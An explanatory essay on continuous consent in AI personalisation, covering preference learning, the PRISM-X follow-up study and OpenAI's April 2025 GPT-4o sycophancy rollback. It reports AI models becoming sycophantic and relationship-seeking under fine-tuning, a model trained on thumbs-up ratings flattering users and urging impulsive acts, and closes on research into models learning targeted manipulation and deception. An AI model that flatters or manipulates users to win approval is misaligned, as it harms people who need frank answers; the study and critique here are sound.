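# Continuous consent in AI personalisation: how systems learn a person's values, and whether the person can change their mind

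## What continuous consent means and how systems learn preferences

Personalisation is the adaptation of an AI system's outputs to one person, using information about that person. For example, a chat assistant might remember its user's job and pitch its explanations accordingly, or a video feed might reorder itself based on last week's viewing. To do this, the system has to estimate what the person wants. People supply some of the evidence on purpose, by rating an answer or writing an instruction, and more without meaning to, through what they click and how long they look at it. In some systems, a second model makes the judgements in the person's place.

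Few people sign anything for each of these steps. One defence of the practice is continuous consent, the idea that people who keep using a personalised system continue to agree to the personalisation, because they can revise or withdraw earlier choices at any time. The phrase has no settled definition in law or research, but related ideas are better defined, especially the "dynamic consent" that medical researchers developed for collections of tissue and data. Whether the defence succeeds depends a good deal on which signals a system reads, where it stores the results, and what happens to those results when a person changes their mind.

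### Three families of channel

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation in terms of how large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, generate text. An ordinary model computes the probability of the next word from the words so far. A personalised model also takes the user into account, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. An earlier paper by the same team, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), separates three things that can vary between users: the values a model adapts to, narrower preferences of style such as length or formality, and knowledge about the person that the model retains. A wrong guess about someone's politics matters more than one about their preferred length, because it can skew every answer on a contested subject.

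A channel is a kind of signal that a system uses to learn what a person wants. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and sorted the channels into three groups.

Explicit feedback is what a person deliberately tells the system, for example by tapping a thumbs-down or typing "keep it under a hundred words". The review counts written principles, ratings, rankings, conversation, sketches and gestures as explicit feedback.

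Implicit feedback is what a system infers from signals that a person did not give as feedback. For example, a viewer abandons a cooking video after four seconds, and the feed then shows fewer cooking videos. Shen and colleagues' general definition covers clicks, viewing time, gaze and heart rate, but the categories they list are options a person discarded, patterns in the person's language, mental states that a system attributes to the person, and the person's social relationships.

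Simulated feedback comes from a model that stands in for a person or a group. Developers use it when real judgements are expensive or impossible to collect. For example, a shop might use a model built from a customer's past orders and reviews to predict which of two messages she would rather receive. A model meant to answer as one particular person would is called a digital twin.

Most of the work in the review relied on explicit feedback, and the reviewers called the implicit and simulated kinds under-explored. This describes research up to early 2024, but commercial ranked feeds had already used clicks for years.

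Kirk and colleagues describe giving explicit signals as a conscious and reflective process, whereas the person is passive when signals are implicit. They expect profiling and invasions of privacy to be more likely when a system learns traits implicitly. But explicit ratings reinforce selection biases more strongly, and they take effort, which may most burden minorities whom the default settings fit worst. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalisation, particularly from implicit signals, yields results that the user would endorse on reflection.

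### Text in the prompt and numbers in the weights

A system's user model is its stored or learned representation of a person. It can be held in two quite different places.

One way to store preferences is as text. The provider keeps a profile, a list of remembered facts or a set of custom instructions, and software adds it to the prompt (the text the model receives) before the user's question. Some systems also keep a larger store of personal documents outside the model and retrieve relevant passages when a question comes in. Neither method changes the model itself. A person who can see the stored sentence "prefers long answers" can delete it, and the system then computes its next answer without it, provided no other copy is still being added to the prompt.

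The other place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. In preference fine-tuning, developers change the weights so that the model produces the outputs people preferred in comparisons. One person's rating affects many weights that everyone else's ratings also affect, so the person can't find their own rating and delete it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that a "digital trace" therefore stays in the weights after someone has formally withdrawn, and continues to affect outputs.

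The division between weights and text is less clean in practice. *Personalisation within bounds* describes personalised systems as branches of a single model, each steered by a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one user. The embedding is unreadable, like weights, but a company can keep it separate from the shared model and delete it, like text. The same information can also be stored in both weights and text. If a provider trains its next model on conversations that contain a user's preferences, editing the user's profile doesn't change what that model learned.

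### Valid consent, and the biobank model

Philosophers and lawyers broadly agree on what makes consent valid, though their lists of conditions differ. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists capacity to consent, adequate information and voluntariness. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". The GDPR also gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time. India's statute sets similar conditions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and any new purpose, including model training, needs fresh consent unless an exemption applies.

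Four of these conditions matter most for personalisation. The person has to be informed of what the system collects and infers. Agreement has to be voluntary, which is doubtful where refusing means losing a service with no real alternative. The German competition authority ruled against Facebook on roughly that ground in 2019. Agreement also has to be specific to a purpose and revocable. Specificity is perhaps the hardest condition to satisfy. Hugging Face gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to record an audiobook and whose synthetic voice could later be used to endorse a politician.

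Consent given once at the start works poorly when the uses of the data keep changing. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) distinguishes "secured" consent, which an organisation obtains once and never revisits, from "sustained" consent, which it reacquires while it collects or uses the data. Sustained consent is the closest established concept to continuous consent. Frequent requests take up people's time and attention, but if requests are rare, what happens to the data can drift away from what people expected. Even so, some of the people interviewed for *Comprehension from Chaos* (2022) wanted to hear from companies periodically, or "every step of the way". *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a system asks for browsing data only when the data become relevant, and prompts people to reflect on their preferences when a decision could have real consequences.

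The most fully worked-out version of sustained consent comes from biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for research that nobody can specify in advance. Biobanks commonly ask for broad consent, meaning that participants agree to general rules under which many researchers may use the material. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) proposed a digital interface instead. Participants can use it to agree to a wide range of uses, ask to be approached case by case, or set different preferences for different kinds of study. It also allows them to change these choices in real time "and to have confidence that these changed choices will take effect".

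To support that confidence, the biobank attaches the participant's choices to the sample or data as a machine-readable policy and binds the two cryptographically, so that a third party who receives the data also receives the limits on its use. Participants can also withdraw from one line of research they object to without leaving the biobank.

Critics objected that participants would tire of consenting repeatedly and that their consent would come to mean less. Kaye and colleagues answered that the interface does not replace broad consent. Someone can choose broad consent, switch off all updates, and return years later. This is a good answer for biobanks, because a silent participant has already made a recorded choice about permission, and their silence leaves it in place. Personalised systems often have no such choice to rely on, since a click on a video doesn't record one.

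Others have since extended the idea. *‘CTRL’* describes an online platform that lets participants in genomic research change their choices over time, and Chockalingam, Kvalvik and Sarshar propose dynamic consent for human-computer interaction and connected devices. In both, people still state what they permit. Continuous consent goes further by treating their use of a system as that statement.

### The argument and its five tests

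Set out in full, the argument for continuous consent has five factual premises and a moral one.

1. The person knows that the system is reading the signal.
2. The person can respond, by objecting, correcting or stopping.
3. A correction changes what the system does.
4. A correction reaches every stored or trained copy of what the system learned.
5. The person's responses are independent of the system's own influence on them.
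6. Someone who could revise or withdraw under these conditions, and goes on using the system, thereby agrees to the personalisation.

Therefore continued use renews the person's consent.

Each factual premise yields a question to ask about a system: awareness, ability to respond, effect, reach and independence. Each can fail separately. Awareness fails when a reader pauses over a headline because the phone rang and does not know that the system counted the pause as interest. The reader cannot correct an inference they don't know about. Ability to respond fails for a patient in a coma, and for a user whose app offers no control for the thing they object to. Effect fails when a "not interested" button does not change the recommendations. Reach fails when the button changes the user's profile but not what a trained model has already learned.

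Independence is harder to establish because people adapt their preferences to what is on offer. Shen and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust revealed preferences as a guide to what people really want. If an assistant spends a year supplying long, flattering answers, its user may come to like them, and their continued approval then partly reflects the assistant's influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls for research on how developers can help people understand the way a relationship with an assistant may shape their preferences, beliefs and values over time. Not every influence should disqualify a response, since teachers and friends also change what people want and we still treat the resulting choices as valid. But it is difficult to say how much influence is too much when the assistant that influences the user also interprets their responses.

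The questions differ in who can answer them. A user can find out whether a control exists and, with some patience, whether it works. Only the company, or an auditor with access to its systems, can trace every copy. Testing independence means comparing the person's responses with how they would have responded without the system's influence, which usually requires an experiment.

Premise 6 faces a different objection, because measurement can't settle whether continuing to use a system counts as agreeing. European and Indian law both require an affirmative act, so continued use alone is not consent by that standard. A defender can reply that the law describes how consent begins, and that an agreement that began properly may continue without being restated, as it does for a biobank participant who chooses to receive no updates. The reply is a good one, but it limits continuous consent to explaining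 how a sound initial agreement stays valid, and it could not make up for the lack of one.

Even that narrower claim depends on what the agreement covered. A person who likes an answer has approved an output, but has not obviously permitted anyone to build a model of them. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for systems that represent a specific person's thinking in order to predict it, simulate it or act in its place. In the paper's hypothetical case, Diego, a patient with depression, never uses the system, so he has no outputs to approve or reject. His clinic builds a twin from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use, and tests treatments on the twin before trying them on him. If he says that involving his family would do harm and the twin predicts otherwise, his standing suffers even before anyone acts on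 the prediction.

On this view, the harm can begin once others trust and use the model's description of a person. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want permission to be tied to a purpose, open to inspection and revocable, with separate justification when a model built for care is used for something else, such as insurance. The distinction holds even for personalisation that a critic might consider too shallow for this to matter, such as the ordinary film recommender, which Bonagiri and colleagues exclude from their definition. This is because the more diligently people correct a system, the more information it holds about them. A user who writes "shorter, please, I read these on the bus" improves the next answer and also adds a fact to the user model.

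### Every signal as a noisy choice

Systems that draw on several channels need some way of weighing a click against a sentence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied a general one. Writing about robots, they proposed to treat any human signal as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less in line with what they want. "Reward" here means a number for how good an outcome is by the person's lights. The probability of a choice is then proportional to an exponential of its reward:

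P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

The actual probability is this expression divided by its sum over all the options. The coefficient β (beta) measures how reliably the signal reflects the preference. At β = 0, the person chooses at random and the signal carries no information. As β grows, the person chooses the better option more often.

For pairwise comparisons, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for turning people's preferences into a training signal. The scheme is new in how widely it applies, since it needs only a set of options and a rule, called grounding, that translates each option into an outcome. For example, the robot treats being switched off as a choice between "stop here" and "carry on as planned", and infers that the plan was worse than stopping. To combine signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities, each with its own β. This assumes that all the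 signals reflect one fixed reward and are independent of one another given that reward.

An example with invented numbers shows the assumption's effect. An assistant considers two possibilities, that its user prefers long answers or that they prefer short ones. The preferred style has a reward of 1 and the other 0. Clicks are weak evidence, with β = 0.5, so a person clicks on the style they prefer about 62% of the time. Explicit requests are stronger evidence, with β = 2, so a person asks for the style they prefer about 88% of the time.

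When a person picks between two styles, the formula makes their choice exp(β) times as probable if they prefer that style as if they prefer the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal moves the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by its own β. Suppose the assistant starts out undecided and then records twenty clicks on long answers, each of which adds 0.5, for a total of 10. The user then changes their mind and begins to ask for short answers, and each request subtracts 2.

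| Evidence so far | Log-odds for "prefers long" | Probability of "prefers long" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clicks on long answers | 10 | 99.995% |
| and 1 request for short | 8 | 99.97% |
| and 3 requests | 4 | 98% |
| and 4 requests | 2 | 88% |
| and 5 requests | 0 | 50% |
| and 6 requests | −2 | 12% |

After five plain requests, the assistant is only back to being undecided, as it was at the start. If it acts on whichever preference looks more probable, it still writes long answers after the user has asked four times for something else.

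The assistant is working as designed. It adds up signals regardless of their order, so a request made today counts exactly as much as the same request made before the first click. This method, averaging, treats the whole history as scattered evidence about a preference that never changed. Revision means that a later choice replaces an earlier one. A system that supported it would set the twenty clicks aside at the first request and start again from −2. Under averaging, the correction changes a number, but the user sees no difference.

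Designers can reduce the problem while keeping the formula. They can raise β for explicit requests; at β = 10, a single request cancels all twenty clicks. Or they can let old evidence fade. If every new signal first shrinks the existing total by a tenth, the twenty clicks amount to about 4.4 instead of 10, and the second request is enough to shift the system towards short answers. But fading also weakens the correction. A user who asks for brevity and then clicks a few long answers out of habit will gradually start getting long answers again.

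Averaging also has some merit. People misspeak, and a request for a short answer may apply only to that day, so a system that rebuilt its user model after every remark would be exhausting to use. But a new signal may be either a noisy report of the old preference or an accurate report of a new one, and the formula can't represent this difference because it allows only one reward. The person knows which it is, so an interface can ask "just this once, or from now on?", though this adds one more question.

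The inference is only as good as the system's assumption about which options the user had. If the assistant offered only long answers, a click on one shows no preference for length, and the correct adjustment is zero. A system that assumes the user chose freely adds 0.5 each time and mistakes its own output for the user's taste. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

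Refusal also counts as evidence. The robot learns about the reward when a person presses the off switch, and also from the person's decision to press it rather than offer a correction, which the paper calls a "meta-choice". This is sensible when a robot is about to knock over a vase, and the person presumably wants it to learn. But the calculation does not include withdrawal, in the sense of ending permission to use data about oneself. A developer has to add that separately, with a rule about which signals the calculation may use.

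## Ratings and written preferences: the PRISM-X experiment

Averaging old signals with new ones works well if people's preferences stay the same, but badly if they change. To find out which is closer to the truth, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 people who had rated AI answers and written down their preferences two years earlier. They also tested whether a model trained on a person's own ratings suits that person better than the alternatives.

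This is close to the most favourable case for continuous consent. Both channels are explicit, the participants knew researchers were collecting their answers, and the researchers invited them to revise what they had written.

### The same people, two years apart

The original ratings come from PRISM, a dataset from a 2023 project that Kirk led. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant described themselves in a survey and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. They then typed prompts, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. Participants gave 68,371 ratings in total, about 46 each. Unlike many preference datasets, PRISM records who gave each rating, which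 is necessary for learning about individuals.

For PRISM-X, in September 2025, the 530 returning participants agreed to take part and to have their new answers linked to their old ones. They had been born in 52 countries, though they lived in 32, and like the original sample they were mostly white and disproportionately Western. Each person completed four rounds. One had no set topic, one was about their values, one was about something controversial, and one was about their emotional wellbeing, a subject that the 2023 conversations had not covered. In every round they typed a prompt, saw one answer from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, before ranking and rating them. Letters hid the models' identities, and the researchers reassigned the letters each round. (A parallel arm put simulated participants through the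 same steps.)

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a freely available Meta model with eight billion weights. Pooled fine-tuning trained it further on everyone's PRISM comparisons together, without identifying who was asking. Personalised fine-tuning used the same comparisons and also learned something about each individual.

The fourth option, personalised prompting, put a description of the person in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. For some participants, the description contained only their demographic details. For others, it also included their own 2023 statement and a profile that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written from their conversations and ratings. Some participants got the 8B version of Llama, and others got a larger version with 70 billion weights.

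### Ten tokens for each person

The personalised model follows the method in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024). Liu Leqi is an author of both papers, so PRISM-X is not a fully independent test of the method, though the blind comparison limits how much this could have affected the results.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The method places ten extra tokens in front of whatever the person types. These are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts them until the model's answers fit the person's past choices. Each participant's ten tokens are a blend of ten templates that all participants share, so only the ten blending weights are specific to that person.

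The training data consist of comparisons: a prompt x, the answer y₁ that the person preferred, the answer y₂ that they rejected, and the person's identity u. For any answer y, we can define a gain:

gain(y, u) = log [ π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x, u) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y when person u's tokens come first, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the original model. The gain is zero if training has left the answer exactly as likely as before, and positive if it has made the answer more likely. Training then minimises this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

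loss = −[ α × log σ(β × (gain(y₁, u) − gain(y₂, u))) + (1 − α) × log σ(β × (gain(y₁, u₀) − gain(y₂, u₀))) ]

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Here it gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers y₁, using β times the gain in place of reward. The loss falls as this probability approaches 1, so training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

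The first half of the formula does this with the person's own tokens. The second half repeats the comparison with the tokens of a generic user, u₀. These tokens capture what everyone has in common, and the model uses them for anyone it has not seen before. The weight α sets the balance between the halves, and Kirk and colleagues set it to 0.5. The coefficient β, also 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from the original. It is different from the β in the noisy-choice formula, which measured a signal's reliability.

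Suppose a participant preferred a short answer to a long one. At the start, both gains are roughly zero, σ gives 0.5, and each half of the formula contributes a loss of about 0.69 before weighting. Training then doubles the probability of the short answer under this person's tokens and halves that of the long one. The difference in gains is now log 4, or about 1.39. After multiplying by β, σ gives two thirds, and the personal half of the loss drops to about 0.41. If another participant made the opposite choice, their two preferences would pull the generic tokens in opposite directions, but their personal tokens could move apart.

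Pooled fine-tuning uses the ordinary version of this objective, with one term and no user tokens. The other training settings were the same, so differences between the two fine-tuned models should come from the user tokens and the extra term that trains them.

A provider could delete someone's ten blending weights and treat them as a generic user from then on, but their comparisons would still have shaped the shared templates, the generic tokens and the model's own weights. A participant who had changed their mind could not edit the tokens and would have to supply new comparisons and wait for another round of training.

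### Which model people preferred

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one, and the generic one to personalised prompting. The first-choice shares below come from rounds in which every model produced its answers without errors. The ratings are shown as differences from the generic model's rating, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Information about the person when answering | First choice after one answer | Rating of the conversation | Rating of how personalised it seemed | Average length of first answer |
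|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | Ten learned tokens | 31.8% | +5.8 | +7.0 | about 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | None | 28.5% | +4.3 | +5.5 | about 355 characters |
| Generic | None | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Personalised prompting | A description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −3.9 | 262 characters |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's preferences. The difference in first choices between personalised and pooled fine-tuning narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. After longer conversations with the models, participants' rankings implied that personalised fine-tuning would beat the generic model 59% of the time, compared with 58% for pooled fine-tuning, and that personalised would beat pooled 51% of the time. Individual data added about 1.5 points on the finer 100-point rating scale, a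 small but statistically significant gain.

These results challenge a common argument for personalisation. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the average becomes direct and suits the 40% badly. PRISM's participants wanted conflicting things, yet pooling their preferences did surprisingly little harm.

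Kirk and colleagues offer two explanations. People may share much of what they want from an AI, or the prompt may reveal enough about a person to predict their preferences. If someone raises the same subjects as in 2023, the pooled model may already have learned what people who raise those subjects tend to prefer. Gârbacea's argument also concerns people far from the average, and a small average gain could hide a large gain for a few of them. So PRISM-X weakens the claim that pooling fails nearly everyone, but leaves open whether it fails a minority.

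The comparison model matters when interpreting other results of this kind. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions, which they estimate from only ten responses. People preferred the resulting answers to default GPT-4o answers 67% of the time. That is a higher win rate than any in PRISM-X, but the comparison was with a generic model, and in PRISM-X a model with no individual tailoring achieved most of the same advantage over a generic model.

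The poor result for prompting needs more caution. Commercial assistants mostly personalise by adding text to the prompt, and Kirk and colleagues expect this to work better with larger models and carefully designed prompts. Their 70B version did no better than the 8B one, and participants rated it about six points lower. But 70 billion weights is still modest by commercial standards, and the researchers had not optimised the prompts. If the result held for stronger models, it would be bad for continuous consent, because developers would have a reason to move preferences from text that a person can read and edit into numbers that they can't.

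Participants were also poor at telling which model had information about them. They rated pooled fine-tuning as more personalised than the generic model, though the pooled model had no information about who they were, and rated prompting as less personalised, though the prompted model was given their details. The answer they picked as most personal was also their favourite 79.4% of the time. It seems that people take a good answer as a sign that the system has information about them. This matters for the awareness question because users evidently can't work out from the answers alone whether a system holds a profile of them, so someone has to tell them.

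### Length and flattery

Some of the preference for fine-tuned models was a preference for longer answers. The researchers had told all four models to keep to about 50 words, but fine-tuned answers were still 49 characters longer than generic ones. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, so this difference would raise the odds by about a quarter.

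When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the odds of personalised fine-tuning being the first choice fell from 1.46 to 1.14 times those of the generic model. For pooled fine-tuning, they fell from 1.31 to 1.02 times, leaving almost no advantage. The disadvantage of personalised prompting disappeared from first choices and rankings, but about half of it remained in the ratings.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that individual tokens capture something beyond length. The first choices and the ratings support this, but in the rankings made after the full conversation, both fine-tuned models had 1.19 times the generic model's odds of coming first after adjusting for length. The adjustment is also uncertain, because people may like a longer answer for its useful details, and participants may have had longer conversations with some models because they already liked them.

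Fine-tuning also changed how the models answered. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned praise) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as friends with shared experiences instead of tools). They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, a useful trait that means giving concrete, tailored answers, and slightly lower on willingness to take a position.

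Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each of the three traits that fine-tuning increased. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.3, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these figures by the changes that fine-tuning produced gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution to the ratings: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they can't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings. But they suggest that a good part of the approval was for helpfulness, and a smaller part for traits that people might not endorse on reflection.

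The result matters for independence because people approve of agreeable answers, training makes the model more agreeable, and people then rate answers that earlier approval has already shaped. Similar reinforcement appeared within single conversations. When a participant's message to a fine-tuned model scored one point higher for sycophancy, the model's reply scored about 0.15 points higher, and a more sycophantic reply was followed by a slightly more sycophantic message from the participant. The effect is small, and 90% of participants got the lowest possible score for sycophancy. But these conversations lasted minutes, in a paid session averaging 52 minutes, and people now talk to assistants for months. PRISM-X can't show whether longer exposure would make participants want more flattery or tire of it, as users of GPT-4o did in April 2025.

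### Rereading one's own preferences

After the last round, the researchers showed each participant their own statement from 2023, asked whether it still represented their preferences, and invited them to edit it until it did. Although 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it still did, 46.8% edited it. The edits were fairly small, averaging 121 characters (roughly twenty words) added, removed or replaced.

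The two groups overlap heavily. Of 530 people, 488 agreed with their old statement and 248 changed it, so at least 206 did both.

One interpretation is that preferences about AI are stable. Participants had much more experience of AI by then, with daily use up from 5.3% to 32.3% and the share who had never used a language model down from 19.4% to 2.1%. If preferences simply followed experience, we would expect more people to have rejected their earlier statements. Kirk and colleagues also used a model to sort the statements into twenty topic groups. Only one group, the wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

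The other reading is that people tend to accept their own old text when they see it. Agreeing takes one click and doesn't require admitting to a change of mind. Participants were also told they need not edit a statement that still fitted, and by then they had spent most of an hour chatting, ranking and rating, paid at £12 an hour. Each 2025 statement began as a copy of the 2023 one, and 53.2% of participants changed nothing, so the stability in topics is weaker evidence than it looks.

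The statements' general wording may also have helped. Kirk and colleagues reproduce one participant's statement, which is mostly about the value of teamwork and hardly mentions what an AI should do. He probably still valued teamwork in 2025.

The researchers could have distinguished between these interpretations by asking half the participants to write a fresh statement before seeing the old one, and then comparing the two. Without such a group, it seems reasonable to conclude that broad principles such as honesty and politeness last for two years, and that the details are less settled. Some edits only fixed spelling or grammar. Others softened a rule with exceptions, made it depend on the situation, replaced it or added limits on what the AI should do.

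Gârbacea expects preferences to change more than the 92.0% figure suggests, because needs shift with expertise, urgency and mood. Both may be right, since a person's general statement of preferences can stay true while the answers they want vary from one occasion to the next.

For continuous consent, the overlap matters more than either percentage. A provider that asked only "does this still represent you?" would have recorded 92.0% agreement and missed at least 206 people who revised the text when they could edit it, even if some only fixed a typo. This suggests that a person's continued use of a system, which involves much less reflection than rereading a statement, is weak evidence that they have nothing to correct.

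The participants also endorsed only part of what the systems held about them. Nobody asked them to check the profile that GPT-4o had written about them, or showed them their ten tokens. The profile of the man who wrote about teamwork included a preference for neutral, factual and concise answers, inferred from his ratings. Participants edited their text after the last conversation, so no model in the experiment used the revised version. PRISM-X therefore shows that people can respond when asked, but not whether a correction changes the answers they get.

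### What people did and what they would accept

The researchers also measured preferences through behaviour, recording which model each person spoke to first after the opening answers and how many messages and characters they sent to each. The model that ranked first on these behavioural measures also ranked first on the explicit measures only about 30% to 39% of the time. With four models, two unrelated measures would match about 25% of the time.

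Even a person's ratings and ranking, given minutes apart about the same four conversations, put the same model first only 68.8% of the time. That is a more realistic ceiling for behaviour than perfect agreement, and behaviour still falls far below it. The behavioural signals were crude, though, because participants had instructions to talk to every model and might send more messages to one that kept misunderstanding them. Companies that track behaviour have far more data and may interpret it better. Still, a system that chose a model by counting messages would usually have given these participants one they hadn't put first.

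Kirk and colleagues finally asked which methods of personalisation people would accept. Participants scored six methods for usefulness, for comfort and for how much control each left them. Averaged over these scales, the two active methods, which rely on deliberate input, scored 74.2 out of 100, and the four passive ones scored 52.5. The passive average covers a wide range:

| Method | Type | Average acceptability |
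|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the person's own words | Active | 76 |
| Ratings of the model's answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic details | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | Passive | 50 |
| Physical reactions recorded by a camera | Passive | 36 |

Without the camera, the passive average would be about 58. Chat history is the most relevant of these to existing assistants, and people scored it 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. The participants had chosen to take part in two paid studies of AI and had just spent an hour giving active feedback, so the wider public might answer differently.

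Kirk and colleagues note that personalised fine-tuning uses one of the two methods participants found most acceptable, learning from ratings. But participants were judging the source of the information. They were told that a model would learn from how a person rates its answers, but not that those ratings would become numbers no one can interpret, or would change a model that other people also use.

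## Thumbs-up ratings in training: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, users' ratings helped change a model that other people also used. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company described the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

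### How the ratings entered training

OpenAI trains a chat model to imitate good answers and then improves it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

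The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Ratings already had some role in training, since OpenAI says it regularly uses them to teach its models to apply its principles.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gives no weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. If a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, a frank answer might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. When ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each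 moved 20% of the weight to ratings would therefore pass when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their responses with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But the company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just used in training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on these ratings whether or not its answers had improved.

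Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it. Despite the testers' unease, the company launched the update because users had approved of it, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation), and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

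OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality or behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It did not promise in either account to stop training on ratings, but said it would revise how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

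The ratings' contribution to the problem is uncertain. OpenAI states as fact that the update included the new rating signal and that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, but it is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes "may have" together caused the shift, and that user feedback "likely" amplified it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In its first account, it had more bluntly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Training the same model with and without the rating signal would help settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such comparison in either account.

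### Approving an answer on someone else's behalf

Suppose a woman tells the assistant about a quarrel with her sister, it takes her side, and she taps thumbs-up. She has approved only that answer to her own question, but training on pooled ratings can make similar answers more likely for everyone, including a man who is about to resign in anger and needs someone to object. She had no authority to agree for him, and he may never have rated anything.

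The A/B test had the same defect on a larger scale, because a small group's approval helped to decide what everyone else received. Rating answers differs from voting in an election, although an election also binds the losing side. Voters know that they are voting and have one vote each, whereas people who rate an answer may think they are only commenting on it, and frequent raters count many times. OpenAI speaks of exploring "broader, democratic feedback", and a fair collective procedure could justify a default model. That justification would be different from continuous consent, which relies on each person being able to revise their own choice.

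A user who disliked the update could do little about it. They could write custom instructions asking for frankness, or tap thumbs-down and add one rating to an enormous pool, but neither would bring back the old model. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to infer it from the model's answers. The rollback was an unusually complete correction and reached everyone about four days after the release had finished, but only OpenAI could order it.

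One remedy is to let each person's feedback change only their own assistant. OpenAI promised more of this after the episode, including a choice of default personalities and real-time feedback. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) notes that by 2026 ChatGPT was asking users questions such as "Do you like this personality?" and adapting its style to their answers. If the adaptation applies only to the person who answered, it doesn't impose their taste on other users. But it gives the system more information about the person whose approval it is trying to win, which makes independence harder to secure.

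### Training a model to find the people it can influence

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns to do when it is trained to win users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier version of the small Meta model in PRISM-X, on ratings from simulated users.

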